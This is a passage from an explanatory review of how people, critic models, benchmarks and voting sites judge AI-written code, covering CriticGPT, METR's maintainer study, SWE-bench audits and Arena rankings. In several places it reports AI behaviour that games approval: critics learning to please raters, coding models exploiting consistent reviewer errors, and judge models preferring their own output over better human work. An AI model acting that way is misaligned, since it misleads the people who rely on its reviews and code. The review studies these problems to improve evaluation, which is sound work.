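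| Efficiency | 74.9% | 69.6% | 10.6% | 19.8% | 78% | 11.3% |
| Security | 59.7% | 22.7% | 73.9% | 3.4% | 87% | 19.2% |

The developers mostly saw no difference in security between the two programs. When they did choose one as more secure, they were usually right. Training a model on their votes would therefore rarely push it towards insecure code, but would do little to push it away. If an insecure habit made programs shorter or easier to read, the developers might well vote for those programs.

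None of the developers reported low confidence in any category. They were "very" confident more often about security than about efficiency, although they scored much lower on security. A developer who does not know about a particular vulnerability has no reason to feel unsure, because both programs look fine. Some developers noted that they could check correctness by testing programs by hand, but that efficiency and security were hard to assess without specialist knowledge.

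Each judgement took 7.8 minutes on average, with correctness taking 6.8 minutes and the other two properties about 9. Three judgements per pair add up to 23.4 minutes of work. Liu and colleagues estimated the cost at $6.10 per pair, assuming California's minimum wage. For developers paid $60 an hour, it would be about $23.

The correctness score probably overstates how well an ordinary reviewer would do. If the three developers made independent errors, a majority score of 84.9% would correspond to about 75% for each developer alone. Shared errors would make the individual figure higher. The developers also had a correct program to compare with the wrong one, which someone reviewing a pull request does not have. Because a person had written every correct program and a model had written every wrong one, differences in style may also have given some answers away.

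The models Liu and colleagues tested on the same pairs had the opposite strengths. The best scored 68.9% on correctness and 99.5% on security. The security pairs came from patterns that an automatic tool can recognise, so they suited models that had read about those patterns. The models date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones.

### What reviewers comment on

Code reviewers at companies look for more than wrong answers. Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009), in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, observed nine reviews at a firm that makes engineering-design software and analysed 23 more by groups of students. They found 759 defects, counting anything the review team agreed was a departure from quality. About three-quarters concerned maintainability, which is how easily other people can understand and change a program later, and had no effect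 on what the program visibly did. Typical examples were uninformative names and functionality in the wrong module.

Other studies found much the same. *Modern Code Reviews in Open-source Projects* classified more than 1,400 changes that programmers made during review in two projects, and again about three in four concerned maintainability. *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, 2015) reported that only about 15% of reviewers' comments at Microsoft pointed to a possible defect, while at least half were about maintainability.

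The Microsoft paper's title is stronger than these figures support. The figures describe what reviewers comment on, not recall, which is the share of real faults that a reviewer finds. Suppose a change contains ten faults in how the program works, and its reviewers find six of them but also make 18 comments about maintainability. Only a quarter of their comments concern how the program works, yet their recall for such faults is 60%. An older estimate, cited by Mäntylä and Lassenius, also puts the share of product defects that reviews catch at 60%. The programmers at the engineering firm had tried out their code before submitting it, which would have removed the most obvious failures, but their colleagues still found roughly nine functional defects per review.

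For training, what reviewers comment on matters as much as the share of faults they find. If a company uses its reviewers' comments as a reward, the reward will mostly concern names, structure and layout. A model could then satisfy most of the comments without getting any better at writing programs that work. Developers do want readable code, though, and a serious bug presumably affects a reviewer's verdict more than a bad name.

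### Large changes, unfamiliar code and reading speed

Reviewers do worse on large changes and on code they do not know. Czerwonka and colleagues found that the share of comments the change's author considered useful fell noticeably once a review covered 20 or more files. When reviewers were new to a part of the codebase, only 33% of their comments were useful, compared with about 67% by their third review of it. The author's opinion is itself a kind of approval, so these figures are only indirect evidence about missed bugs. They are still discouraging for RLHF, because a contractor who rates a model's answers is almost always seeing the code for the first time.

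There is less evidence on reading speed. The blog Entropic Thoughts, citing the 2010 book *Making Software*, reports that reviewers find roughly one defect every ten minutes during their first hour of reviewing in a day, as long as they read less than about 50 lines in each ten minutes. At that pace, a reviewer would read 300 lines in an hour and find about six defects. A change of 1,000 lines would take three hours and 20 minutes, but the reported rate applies only to the first hour.

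The students in the 2009 study were more careful than that. They spent an average of 88 minutes preparing to discuss 188 lines, or about two lines a minute. Few companies could spend this much time on every change. Czerwonka and colleagues reported that developers already spent an average of six hours a week on reviews, and that the median review took about 24 hours to receive all its approvals.

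### When reviewers know that a model wrote the code

These studies of professional review predate AI-written code, and reviewers may behave differently when they know a model wrote the code. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tested this with 32 practitioners from 20 organisations. Each spent up to ten minutes reviewing each of four Python files, about 77 lines long, while a device tracked their eyes. People had written all the code before ChatGPT existed, apart from some faults the researchers added. Some passages carried a label saying a fictional tool, CodeForgeAI, had generated them, along with the supposed prompt. Other participants saw the same passages without the label, so differences in the code could not explain differences in reading.

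The label made people look at the code for longer, by up to 60% when the code was more complex. But their eyes moved in jumps of about the same length, which the researchers took to mean that they read no more thoroughly. Twenty of the 32 participants said they had judged labelled and unlabelled code by the same criteria, and 14 used the prompt to work out what the code was supposed to do.

Khojah and colleagues did not count how many faults people found. They mention an earlier eye-tracking study in which people who looked longer at faulty code found more bugs, so the label may have helped people find faults, or it may only have made them hesitate.

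*From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) is a more direct but much smaller study. In it, 14 developers worked with an AI assistant on code that had security problems nobody had mentioned to them. Two caught such a problem. One noticed that the assistant's code for updating a user profile took the user's identity from the submitted form, so anyone could edit anyone else's profile by changing a value. The other asked the assistant about further security concerns, and it named one that the developer had not thought of. The remaining 12 either did not check for security or were satisfied with code that still had vulnerabilities. This fits the many ties in Liu and colleagues' security comparisons, although these developers were writing software and nobody had asked them for a security review.

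Stronger evidence may take a while. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (October 2026) still listed reviewers' fatigue, calibration and tendency to trust automated output among the subjects that needed controlled studies.

### Planting bugs to train a critic

The developer who asked the assistant about security was using a model to review a model's work, an idea OpenAI had already been developing. In OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), people found flaws in summaries much more often when they could read a model's critique. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) applied the approach to code with CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family. CriticGPT received a question and a program written in answer, and produced a list of comments, each attached to a quoted passage of the program.

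In one example, GPT-4 wrote a program that should open files only inside a folder called "/safedir". The program checked whether the file's full path started with "/safedir". CriticGPT pointed out that files in a folder with a similar name would also pass. For instance, the path of a file in "/safedir-private" also starts with "/safedir". In the same review, CriticGPT exaggerated several lesser problems.

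To train such a critic, OpenAI needed programs with known faults. It paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, which the researchers called tampering. In one case, ChatGPT had written a function that creates a list of n separate empty lists. The contractor changed it so that the result contained the same list n times, so adding an item to one entry would add it to all of them. The contractor then described the bug as if they had found it in a code review.

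The contractors also had to make the bugs hard to find. They ran an existing critic on the altered program three times and were asked to check that it missed the bug at least once. This requirement made the bugs noticeably subtler, even though OpenAI did not strictly enforce it. The researchers replaced the critic with a newer version twice during the project, so some of the data consisted of bugs that an early CriticGPT had missed.

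Next, the same contractor compared four critiques of the altered program, three written by models and one based on the contractor's own description of the bug. They rated each critique from 1 to 7 on several questions, such as whether it mentioned the inserted bug, whether it missed any other severe problem, and whether it contained a trivial complaint or a fake problem, and also gave it an overall rating. Contractors did not know the source of each critique, but they tended to overrate the one based on their own description.

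From there the method was ordinary RLHF, with a reward model trained on the overall ratings.

### Missed bugs against invented ones

A critic that lists more problems is more likely to include the real one, but it also reports more that don't exist. Longer lists therefore tend to raise recall and lower precision, the share of reported faults that are real. Checking a false report takes a reviewer's time, and the report may lead them to reject a correct program.

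CriticGPT dealt with this through a search. The program that ran the search forced the model to begin a comment by quoting some code, and generated four continuations. It kept the two that the reward model scored highest and repeated the process from those, for four rounds in total, which produced 28 candidate critiques. It then chose the critique with the highest value of

reward-model score + length modifier × number of quoted passages.

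The length modifier sets how much the search favours longer critiques. Suppose one critique scores 2.0 and quotes three passages, while another scores 1.4 and quotes five. With a modifier of 0.1 their totals are 2.3 and 1.9, so the search picks the shorter one. With a modifier of 0.5 the totals are 3.5 and 3.9, and it picks the longer one.

OpenAI could therefore choose a balance without retraining the critic. At the standard setting, the critic quoted about four passages per critique. But the researchers did not know which balance would produce the best training data. To find out, they would have had to collect a set of human ratings at each setting and train a model on each set, which they considered too expensive.

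### How people, models and pairs of both performed

For comparison, contractors from the group that rated ChatGPT's answers also wrote critiques. They reported a median of five years' Python experience. They could run the code and look things up, and they took a median of about 50 minutes per program, five times as long as the students in the 2024 experiment were allowed.

The contractors still caught far fewer of the inserted bugs than CriticGPT did. When other contractors compared critiques of these programs, they preferred CriticGPT's to the human ones more than 80% of the time. McAleese and colleagues thought the main reason was that people wrote shorter reviews with fewer comments. The contractors also sometimes lacked knowledge they needed, such as how a particular Python library works, and some of the bugs were very hard.

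CriticGPT had an advantage here because it had trained on bugs of the same kind. But ordinary ChatGPT, which had not, also caught many more bugs than the contractors when the researchers asked it for a critique. CriticGPT caught considerably more than ChatGPT. By a rough extrapolation, OpenAI would have needed about 30 times as much computing power in initial training to get the same improvement from a larger model.

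The researchers also used programs in which an earlier rater had found a real error by ChatGPT, because inserted bugs differ from the mistakes that models naturally make. The contractors' preferences were less one-sided on these programs.

| Comparison on naturally occurring errors | First critique preferred | 69% interval |
|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT over a person | 62.8% | 60.5–65.1% |
| CriticGPT over ChatGPT | 62.7% | 59.6–65.8% |
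| A person with CriticGPT over a person alone | 60.4% | 58.0–62.8% |

The more usual 95% intervals would be nearly twice as wide, but all three would stay above 50%. The first two rows suggest that contractors rated ordinary ChatGPT's critiques about as highly as people's on these errors. Most of CriticGPT's lead therefore came from its special training.

OpenAI's public announcement, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), says that people with the critic "outperform those without help 60% of the time" (last row). That wording is too strong, because the figure measures how often another contractor preferred the assisted critique, not how many bugs it caught. A person had also already noticed each error in this set, so it contains none of the hidden errors that training on approval tends to leave behind.

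People working with the critic started from a review that already contained its comments. They often kept or deleted these comments, and less often added new ones. Their reviews were much more comprehensive than those of people working alone. Compared with the reviews the critic wrote by itself, theirs contained fewer invented problems but were no more comprehensive.

That may be partly because OpenAI's pre-filled form showed people the critic's comments first. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) describes a controlled experiment in which some developers received an automated review before writing their own. They found no more of the planted issues than developers who worked without one, and hardly any that the automated review had not already listed. The study suggests showing people the automated review only after they have submitted their own. OpenAI's results may therefore understate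 what a person and a critic could find together.

### Errors in answers rated "flawless"

OpenAI also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, another person reviewed the answer with the critique and agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, second raters gave "flawless" answers similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. Most of the tasks did not involve code, although the critic had been specially trained on programs.

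The 24% is a share of the answers that the critic flagged, not of all the "flawless" data. If the critic had flagged a quarter of the answers, the confirmed problems would amount to 6% of the whole, the same share that second raters found without help. Even then, the critic would have saved reviewers a lot of work, because they would have found 24 bad answers in every 100 they reviewed instead of six.

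Some of the 24% may also be wrong, because the reviewers had just read an argument that the answer was faulty and nobody had an independent way to check. OpenAI acknowledges in its announcement that trainers sometimes make labelling mistakes after seeing a problem the critic invented.

### A comparison settled by tests

McAleese and colleagues ran one experiment with an independent check, described in an appendix. They collected pairs of solutions to difficult competition problems, with one solution in each pair that passed the tests and one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to decide which one had passed, without running any code. Some also saw the critic's comments on both solutions.

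The critic did not significantly help. The researchers suspected that this was due to the amount of computation, because they had sampled many solutions to find pairs that people struggled to tell apart but gave the critic only one attempt at each. They also used an early critic without the search.

This result is more relevant to training on approval than the preference figures are, because training also selects for programs that get past the reviewer. The researchers looked for wrong programs that were hard to tell from right ones and found them, and a critic that did well on planted bugs was not much help with these programs. A stronger critic with more attempts might have helped more, and models have improved a great deal since. But this experiment is a reason to test critics on programs selected for being hard to judge.

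Some faults are also hard to find because the code does not show what it was supposed to do. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) planted bugs in short functions and had AI models review them. Claude found all five textbook bugs, such as a loop that stops one step too early, in every run. Other functions were wrong only by the conventions of a particular field. One always divided by 365 to calculate part-year insurance premiums, although the convention was to use the actual number of days. Detection of these faults ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model and how obscure the convention was. The exact rates mean little with five functions per experiment. Still, even a very capable critic would have to guess a rule it had not been given.

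### Who checks the critic?

A critic trained on human ratings can learn to please its raters, just as a coding model can, because raters can misjudge critiques as well as code. When a critic confidently describes an obscure bug, a rater who cannot tell whether it is real may rate an invented bug as highly as a real one.

The inserted bugs were OpenAI's main protection against this. The contractor who compared the critiques had inserted the bug, so they could easily tell which critiques had found it. Contractors agreed with each other much more about whether a critique mentioned a known bug than about whether it was comprehensive. On ordinary low-rated code with no known bug, they often disagreed about which of two critiques was better. Critics trained without inserted bugs did far worse, though GPT-4 rather than people graded that comparison.

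But a known bug lets the contractor check only one of the comments in a critique. The contractor still has to judge the others unaided, and the overall rating that the reward model learns to predict depends on all of them. The search then uses that reward model again to pick critiques, which increases the effect of any mistakes it makes.

The choice of bugs affects the critic too. Before the search was added, CriticGPT learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. It could be less comprehensive than ordinary ChatGPT on naturally occurring errors, although it also invented fewer problems. The search made up for this by producing longer critiques. McAleese and colleagues suggested training models to insert the bugs, since those bugs might be closer to the mistakes models really make.

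The researchers also assumed that if raters caught more bugs, a model trained on their ratings would write better code. They did not test this, because it would have meant training coding models on ratings made with and without the critic's help and comparing the results. They said the assumption might fail because different raters' mistakes partly cancel out, whereas a critic that steers all raters towards the same mistake gives the coding model a consistent error to exploit. The programs in the study were also short and self-contained. OpenAI later wrote that CriticGPT had shaped its methods but was not suitable for deployment.

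## Project maintainers reviewing code that had passed its tests

The maintainers of an open-source project decide which changes go into it. They know the code well and have to keep working with what they accept, whereas the students and contractors in the earlier experiments judged short programs that nobody was going to use. In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had four maintainers review AI-written changes, most of which had passed the projects' own tests. The maintainers rejected more than half of the AI-written changes that had passed, and about a third of a set of human-written changes that their projects had previously accepted.

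### How SWE-bench Verified grades a fix

The changes came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark whose scores AI companies routinely quoted when they released a new model. Each task is a real issue (a bug report or a request) from one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and has to write a fix without seeing the tests that will check it. Some of the tests fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. Others already pass and should still pass afterward, which guards against breaking something else. A fix counts as correct only if it passes every test.

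Both the tasks and the new tests come from the pull requests that fixed the issues. The people who wrote those tests wrote them for their own fix, so they can be a poor match for a different one. The first version of SWE-bench (2023) had many such mismatches, so OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three engineers per task, and kept 500. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented this subset as a more reliable measure of whether models can solve real software issues.

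Most of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified are small. Engineers estimated that 39% would take under 15 minutes and another 52% under an hour (Brand and Denain, 2025, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*). Nearly half of the 500 come from one project, the web framework Django.

### Four maintainers and 296 changes

METR recruited two maintainers of scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one of Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one of pytest (a testing tool). These three projects account for 95 of the 500 tasks. Five AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025 wrote the fixes, each making one attempt per task.

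Of the 296 AI-written changes, 265 had passed the tests. METR used the 31 that had failed to check whether valid fixes were failing the tests, and found such a fix for only one of 27 issues. In its main results, METR therefore assumed that maintainers would reject any change that failed the tests.

The maintainers worked on GitHub, where they normally review code, and either accepted each change or asked for revisions and gave a main reason. They knew that people had written some of the changes, but METR did not tell them which. They may have guessed in some cases, because AI-written code has recognisable patterns and the human fixes were already part of the projects.

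Hiding the source matters because many reviewers hold AI authorship against a change. In the survey reported in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, reviewers rated how willing they would be to accept, without asking for further explanation, a change that had passed its automatic checks. For refactoring, which reorganises code without altering what it does, 146 respondents were less willing to accept the AI-written version and 21 were more willing. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) describes cases in which the only stated objection was that the code looked AI-generated. Maintainers closed most of the pull requests in that study without comment. A project's ordinary record of merged and rejected changes therefore partly reflects what its maintainers think of AI.

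### Adjusting for a 68% baseline

To find out how strict the maintainers were, METR also gave them 47 of the original human fixes, picked at random. All 47 pass the tests, and the projects had merged every one. The maintainers accepted 68% of them.

METR treated that figure as a score of 100% and divided each model's acceptance rate by it. If maintainers accept a model's fix on 34% of tasks, its adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%. Test scores need no adjustment because the human fixes always pass the tests.

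On average, the models' test scores were 24.2 percentage points above their adjusted acceptance rates, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, which divides the acceptance rate by 0.68, the gap was 34.9 points. Together, these gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of tasks on average, and that maintainers accepted their fixes on about 23% before the adjustment.

| | Share of all tasks | Share of fixes that passed the tests |
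|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 58% | 100% |
| Accepted by maintainers | 23% | 39% |
| Accepted, after adjustment | 33% | 58% |

The maintainers accepted about 39% of the AI-written fixes that had passed the tests, compared with 68% of the human ones. METR says that roughly half of the passing AI fixes would not be merged, even after adjusting for the acceptance rate of human fixes. Calculated from these averages, the share is 42%.

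The adjustment is rough, partly because the baseline comes from only 47 human fixes. Its 95% interval runs from about 54% to 80%, and METR's standard error does not include this uncertainty. A baseline of 54% would shrink the gap to about 16 points and one of 80% would widen it to 29, so there is clearly a gap either way. Dividing by the baseline also assumes that maintainers never accept a change they should reject. If they wrongly accepted 10% of such changes, only about half of the passing AI fixes would be fit to merge, rather than 58%.

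### Why maintainers rejected work that projects had once accepted

Maintainers rejected 32% of the human fixes. Some of these may never have been very good, and others may have fallen short because standards had risen since. The rest were presumably rejected as a matter of taste. The maintainers also rated how close each change was to being mergeable. The human fixes averaged about 90%, and around 85% of them scored 80% or higher, so most of the disagreement was about finishing touches.

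This let METR check whether fussiness about details explained the main result. It counted a fix as a success if it passed the tests and the maintainer thought it was more than 80% complete. The AI-written fixes still scored 23.8 points below their test scores, before any adjustment.

Only one maintainer reviewed each change, so the study does not show how often two maintainers would disagree about the same code today. The gap between tests and maintainers was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest, but pytest had a single reviewer, so either the project or that reviewer may have been unusually strict.

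This noise is a serious drawback for training. A model rewarded on one maintainer's verdict would get no reward for about a third of the changes that met the standard the project had actually applied. More reviewers would reduce the random part of that error, but more verdicts from the same maintainer would not correct for that person's consistent dislike of a certain style.

### Fixes that passed and did not work

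Many rejections were for poor code quality, such as verbose code or code that ignored the project's conventions. Others were for basic functional errors, which are more serious. METR called their share "a meaningful chunk", as quoted in The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. In those cases the maintainer thought the fix did not solve the problem or had bugs of its own, although it had passed every test. METR had told the maintainers that the changes had passed, which gave them some reason to trust that the code worked. Maintainers can still be wrong about a bug, particularly without the automatic checks that normally run on a pull request, so their verdicts are strong evidence of faults but not proof.

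The mix of reasons differed from model to model.

| Model | Fixes that passed the tests | What the maintainers' verdicts showed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | Many more accepted than for 3.5 Sonnet, but also more functional faults |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | Hardly more accepted than for 3.7 Sonnet; more fixes rejected only for quality |
| GPT-5 | 61 | Much weaker code quality than the Claude models |
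| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | Mainly better code quality than Opus 4 |

Test scores were a poor guide to the change in code quality at two of the steps from one model to the next. Opus 4 passed the tests on nine more tasks than 3.7 Sonnet, but the maintainers accepted hardly any more of its work. Sonnet 4.5 passed on only three more tasks than Opus 4, but its code was noticeably better.

METR also looked at whether the gap was growing and found only weak evidence that it was. The models' adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than their test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only the models that had been the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, and for scikit-learn alone the gap shrank.

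METR also expressed the gap in time by estimating how long a person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. For Sonnet 4.5, the estimate was about 50 minutes based on the tests and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' decisions. These figures are shaky because the benchmark has few long tasks. Joel Becker, who co-wrote the study, was fairly relaxed about the gap. He argued that AI capabilities double every three to six months, so even a tenfold gap would close fast. At that rate, a sixfold gap would close in 8 to 16 months.

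### First drafts by older models

The models had no chance to revise their work. A person who submits a pull request usually gets comments and tries again, and the human fixes in the comparison had already been through that process. METR says it is not claiming that the models could not write mergeable code, and it thinks better prompting could have removed many of the complaints about quality. A single round of comments might also have removed many of them.

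Other conditions favoured the models. METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which projects normally require, and removed stray debugging files before the review. The newest model in the study was Sonnet 4.5, several generations behind the best models of December 2026. The 39% figure is best read as an acceptance rate for first drafts by models from 2024 and 2025.

METR's earlier *Research Update* (2025) reported a starker result. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two large open-source projects, and its work passed the human authors' tests 38% of the time. METR staff then reviewed 15 of its pull requests and judged that none could be merged as submitted. All 15 had at least three kinds of problem, such as missing documentation, inadequate tests or untidy formatting. They estimated that the four that had passed the tests would need an average of 26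 minutes of repairs each. One of those four did not correctly resolve its issue.

The two studies differ too much to show that acceptance rose from zero to 39%. The 2025 tasks were far larger, with human solutions averaging more than 500 lines, against about 17 in the 2026 sample. The 2025 reviewers were not maintainers, knew that an AI had written the code, and counted missing tests as a failure. METR also had no human baseline in 2025, so nobody knows how many accepted human changes those reviewers would have rejected. Only four pull requests passed the tests in that study, and if each had a 40% chance of being mergeable, there would still be about a 13% chance that none were.

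### Tests that reject good code

OpenAI has since audited SWE-bench Verified, which it helped to build. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 had not reliably solved in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of these tasks.

The most common fault was tests that required details nobody had asked for. In a task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function called "get_annotation". That name doesn't appear in the issue, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. Other tests cover work outside the task. One pull request to sympy, a mathematics library, fixed three issues, but the model receives the description of only one, and the tests check all three.

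About 16% of the benchmark's tasks are faulty even if every task outside the audit is sound. Brand and Denain had estimated an error rate of 5 to 10%.

These tests reject good fixes rather than letting bad ones through. OpenAI audited tasks that a model often failed, which tends to reveal over-strict tests but miss lenient ones, because a lenient test makes its task look easy. METR's maintainers were able to catch the effects of lenient tests because they mostly reviewed changes that had passed. The audit casts some doubt on METR's assumption that maintainers would reject any change the tests had rejected. If that assumption is wrong, the 24-point gap is slightly too wide. The comparison between 39% and 68% is unaffected because it involves only changes that passed.

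The audit also found that the models' training data included some of the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one Django task, the tests require a parameter that the issue does not mention, but the model had learned it from the project's release notes.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. It then audited SWE-Bench Pro, estimated that about 30% of its 731 public tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. This audit looked for lenient tests, which cover too little of the requested feature. The engineers chose these as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, while a review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, put the figure at 4.1%.

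### Asking maintainers to write the rules

Cognition, which sells an AI programming agent called Devin, tried to avoid both the faulty tests and the noisy verdicts with a benchmark of 150 tasks, described in *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026). The maintainers of 36 projects wrote down in advance what would make a change mergeable. They spent more than 40 hours on each task. Some criteria are blockers, and a change that fails any of these scores zero. Otherwise, its score is a weighted total of the criteria it meets. Tests check whether the code works, and an AI model judges qualities such as readability. If the agent has to write tests, the benchmark runs them on the old, broken code, where they should fail.

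One task was to add a function that prints every warning in a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and sent the rest straight to the error output. Users would see the same text either way, and no test of the program's current behaviour could detect the difference. The maintainer had still made this a blocker, because if someone later changes where the function sends its warnings, the first line will go to one place and the rest to another.

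Each task's creator acts as a lazy or dishonest programmer and tries to get a bad solution accepted, in order to find gaps in the criteria. Cognition reports a false positive rate 81% lower than SWE-Bench Pro's, although elsewhere in the announcement the figure also covers good solutions that were wrongly rejected. Fixed criteria should make grading more consistent than judging each solution afresh. They do not remove disagreement among maintainers, because another maintainer of the same project might have accepted the split warning.

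When the benchmark came out in June 2026, Opus 4.8 had the best score on the 100 hardest tasks, at 34.3%. Cognition later revised the benchmark to version 1.1, and in October *FrontierCode 2.0* (Cognition, 2026) introduced larger tasks and stricter criteria.

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
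| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% |

These percentages are average scores, not the share of changes a maintainer would accept, so they cannot be compared with METR's 39%. But they suggest that recent models still often fall short of what maintainers want on hard tasks.

In September, Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) advertised the company's own model with its score of 50.0% on version 1.1, within a point of the more expensive Claude Fable 5.1. On version 2.0, SWE-2 dropped from third to last of these six. The harder tasks could account for nearly all of the fall, since SWE-2 lost 52% of its score and three of the other models lost between 40% and 48%. But Cognition both wrote the benchmark and trained SWE-2, so it could have fitted one to the other, even unintentionally, though it did publish the lower score itself.

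### What projects merge in practice

Actual merge rates can be much higher than METR's. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) found that projects merged 73.5% of the AI-written refactorings it examined. Many of the merged changes introduced new warnings from an automatic code checker, often while removing old ones. Some triggered security warnings, with no visible discussion of them in the pull requests. The people who opened these pull requests could also revise them, or hold back the worst ones, before anyone decided whether to merge them.

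Changes in merge rates over time are also hard to interpret. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that the rate had risen for some kinds of work, including new functions, and fallen for others. A falling rate could mean that the code got worse, the tasks got harder, or maintainers learned to be more careful.

A merged change may not do what it was meant to do. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) repeatedly timed each of 30 merged changes in which AI agents had tried to make software faster, using workloads of three sizes. Eight made the software slower at one of the sizes. In 14 of the 30, generated tests revealed a change in the program's behaviour that was not mentioned in the pull request. Maintainers had little evidence to judge these changes by, since most of the tests merged with them also pass on the old, slow code.

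## Choosing models by developers' votes and by judge models

Asking maintainers to review every new model's code would be slow and expensive. Public voting sites compare models more cheaply by showing visitors the work of two unnamed models and asking which they prefer. The largest, LMArena (now called Arena), opened its Code Arena in November 2025.

LMArena's *The Next Stage of AI Coding Evaluation Is Here* describes an evaluation in which a visitor types a request such as "Build a markdown editor with dark mode", and two models each write a web app. The visitor can read the source files and use both running apps before voting. Visitors are meant to judge whether the app works, how easy it is to use, how closely it matches the request and how it looks. Since July 2026 the apps can also have databases and user accounts, according to Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026).

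Running the code makes some differences obvious. *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes two photo gallery programs whose source code looks equally reasonable, though only one produces a clean, working grid of pictures. But voters learn only about what they try. A few minutes of clicking won't reveal that an app stores passwords unprotected or loses an order when two customers buy at once. The paid developers described earlier mostly saw no difference in security between two programs, and a visitor who asked for a markdown editor has less reason than they did to check.

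### From votes to a ranking

Most voting sites use the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model i a strength βᵢ and assumes that voters prefer model i to model j with probability

e^βᵢ / (e^βᵢ + e^βⱼ).

The site chooses the strengths that make the votes it received most likely. It then usually rescales them so that a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one.

On 9 February 2026, Arena (2026) ranked 40 models on Code Arena from 143,756 votes. The top three scored 1576, 1569 and 1503, so the leader should beat the second model 51% of the time and the third 60% of the time. The margins of error for the top two were 20 and 17 points, so it was unclear which was better.

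The formula puts all models on a single scale. If voters prefer A to B by three to one, and B to C by three to one, it predicts that they will prefer A to C by nine to one. When the votes don't fit this pattern, the strengths are a compromise. Suppose 70% of voters want web pages and prefer X's work 60% of the time, while the other 30% want algorithms and prefer Y's work 70% of the time. X wins 51% of all votes and ranks higher, although Y is the better choice for someone who needs algorithms.

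Scores also depend only on comparisons between models. Voters on BigCodeArena could answer "both bad", but the ranking counted this as a tie, the same as a vote that two programs were equally good. A model can therefore rank first even if many of its programs fail, as long as its rivals' programs fail more often or more visibly.

### Models that stand in for voters

Votes take time to accumulate, so developers also use AI models to predict them. One way is to prompt a general-purpose model with two programs and ask it to choose, which makes it a judge model. Another is to train a reward model on past choices. The reward model gives each program a score r, and training minimises

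−log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)),

where σ turns the difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with a strength for each program instead of each AI model. If the preferred program scores one point higher, the model gives the human choice a probability of 73% and the loss is 0.31. If it scores one point lower, the loss is 1.31, and training adjusts the model more strongly.

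In July 2026 Arena introduced AutoEval, which ranks new models with reward models based on millions of its users' preferences until enough people have voted. In its announcement of the code platform's version with databases, Arena also promotes the platform to AI companies as a source of training data. The same kind of vote can help train a model, supply its first score and decide its final rank, so an error that voters share would go unnoticed at all three stages.

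Judge models are only moderately good at predicting votes. Zhuo and colleagues tested 15 models on the 4,731 votes cast by users who had run the code and exchanged at least two messages with the models. The judges could choose either program or a tie. The best judge agreed with the voters 66% of the time. Thirteen of the 15 did better when they also received the results of running the code, such as screenshots. GPT-4o, for example, improved from 55% to 64%, though one judge fell from 57% to 47%.

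A judge that often disagrees with individual voters can still rank models well if its errors are random, but not if it consistently prefers one model's work. When Zhuo and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to judge an automatic version of their ranking, they excluded that model from the ranking in case it favoured its own answers. Excluding it would not remove any preference it might have for closely related models, and two other Claude models tied for second place.

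In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI reported that the models it tested on tasks from the group's own work preferred their own output to better human work. If a company let a model choose between its own patch and an employee's, the model could likewise choose its own even when the employee's was better.

Most reward models have also learned little about code beyond whether it works. *Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026) tested dozens of them on pairs of programs that differed in correctness, speed, memory use, readability or security. AceCodeRM-32B, a reward model made for code, chose the correct program 74% of the time but the more secure one only 50% of the time, no better than guessing.

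Paul and colleagues then trained their own reward models on more than 350,000 pairs. Many came from programmers' changes to public projects, with the later version treated as the better one. The user can tell the model which quality to judge. The largest model chose correctly on 92% of pairs, including 95% of the security pairs. The test included pairs collected in much the same way as the training data, though from different projects, so the model may do less well elsewhere. Still, the result suggests that a reward model can learn something from records of deliberate security fixes that it can't learn from casual votes.

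### Where judges and developers disagree

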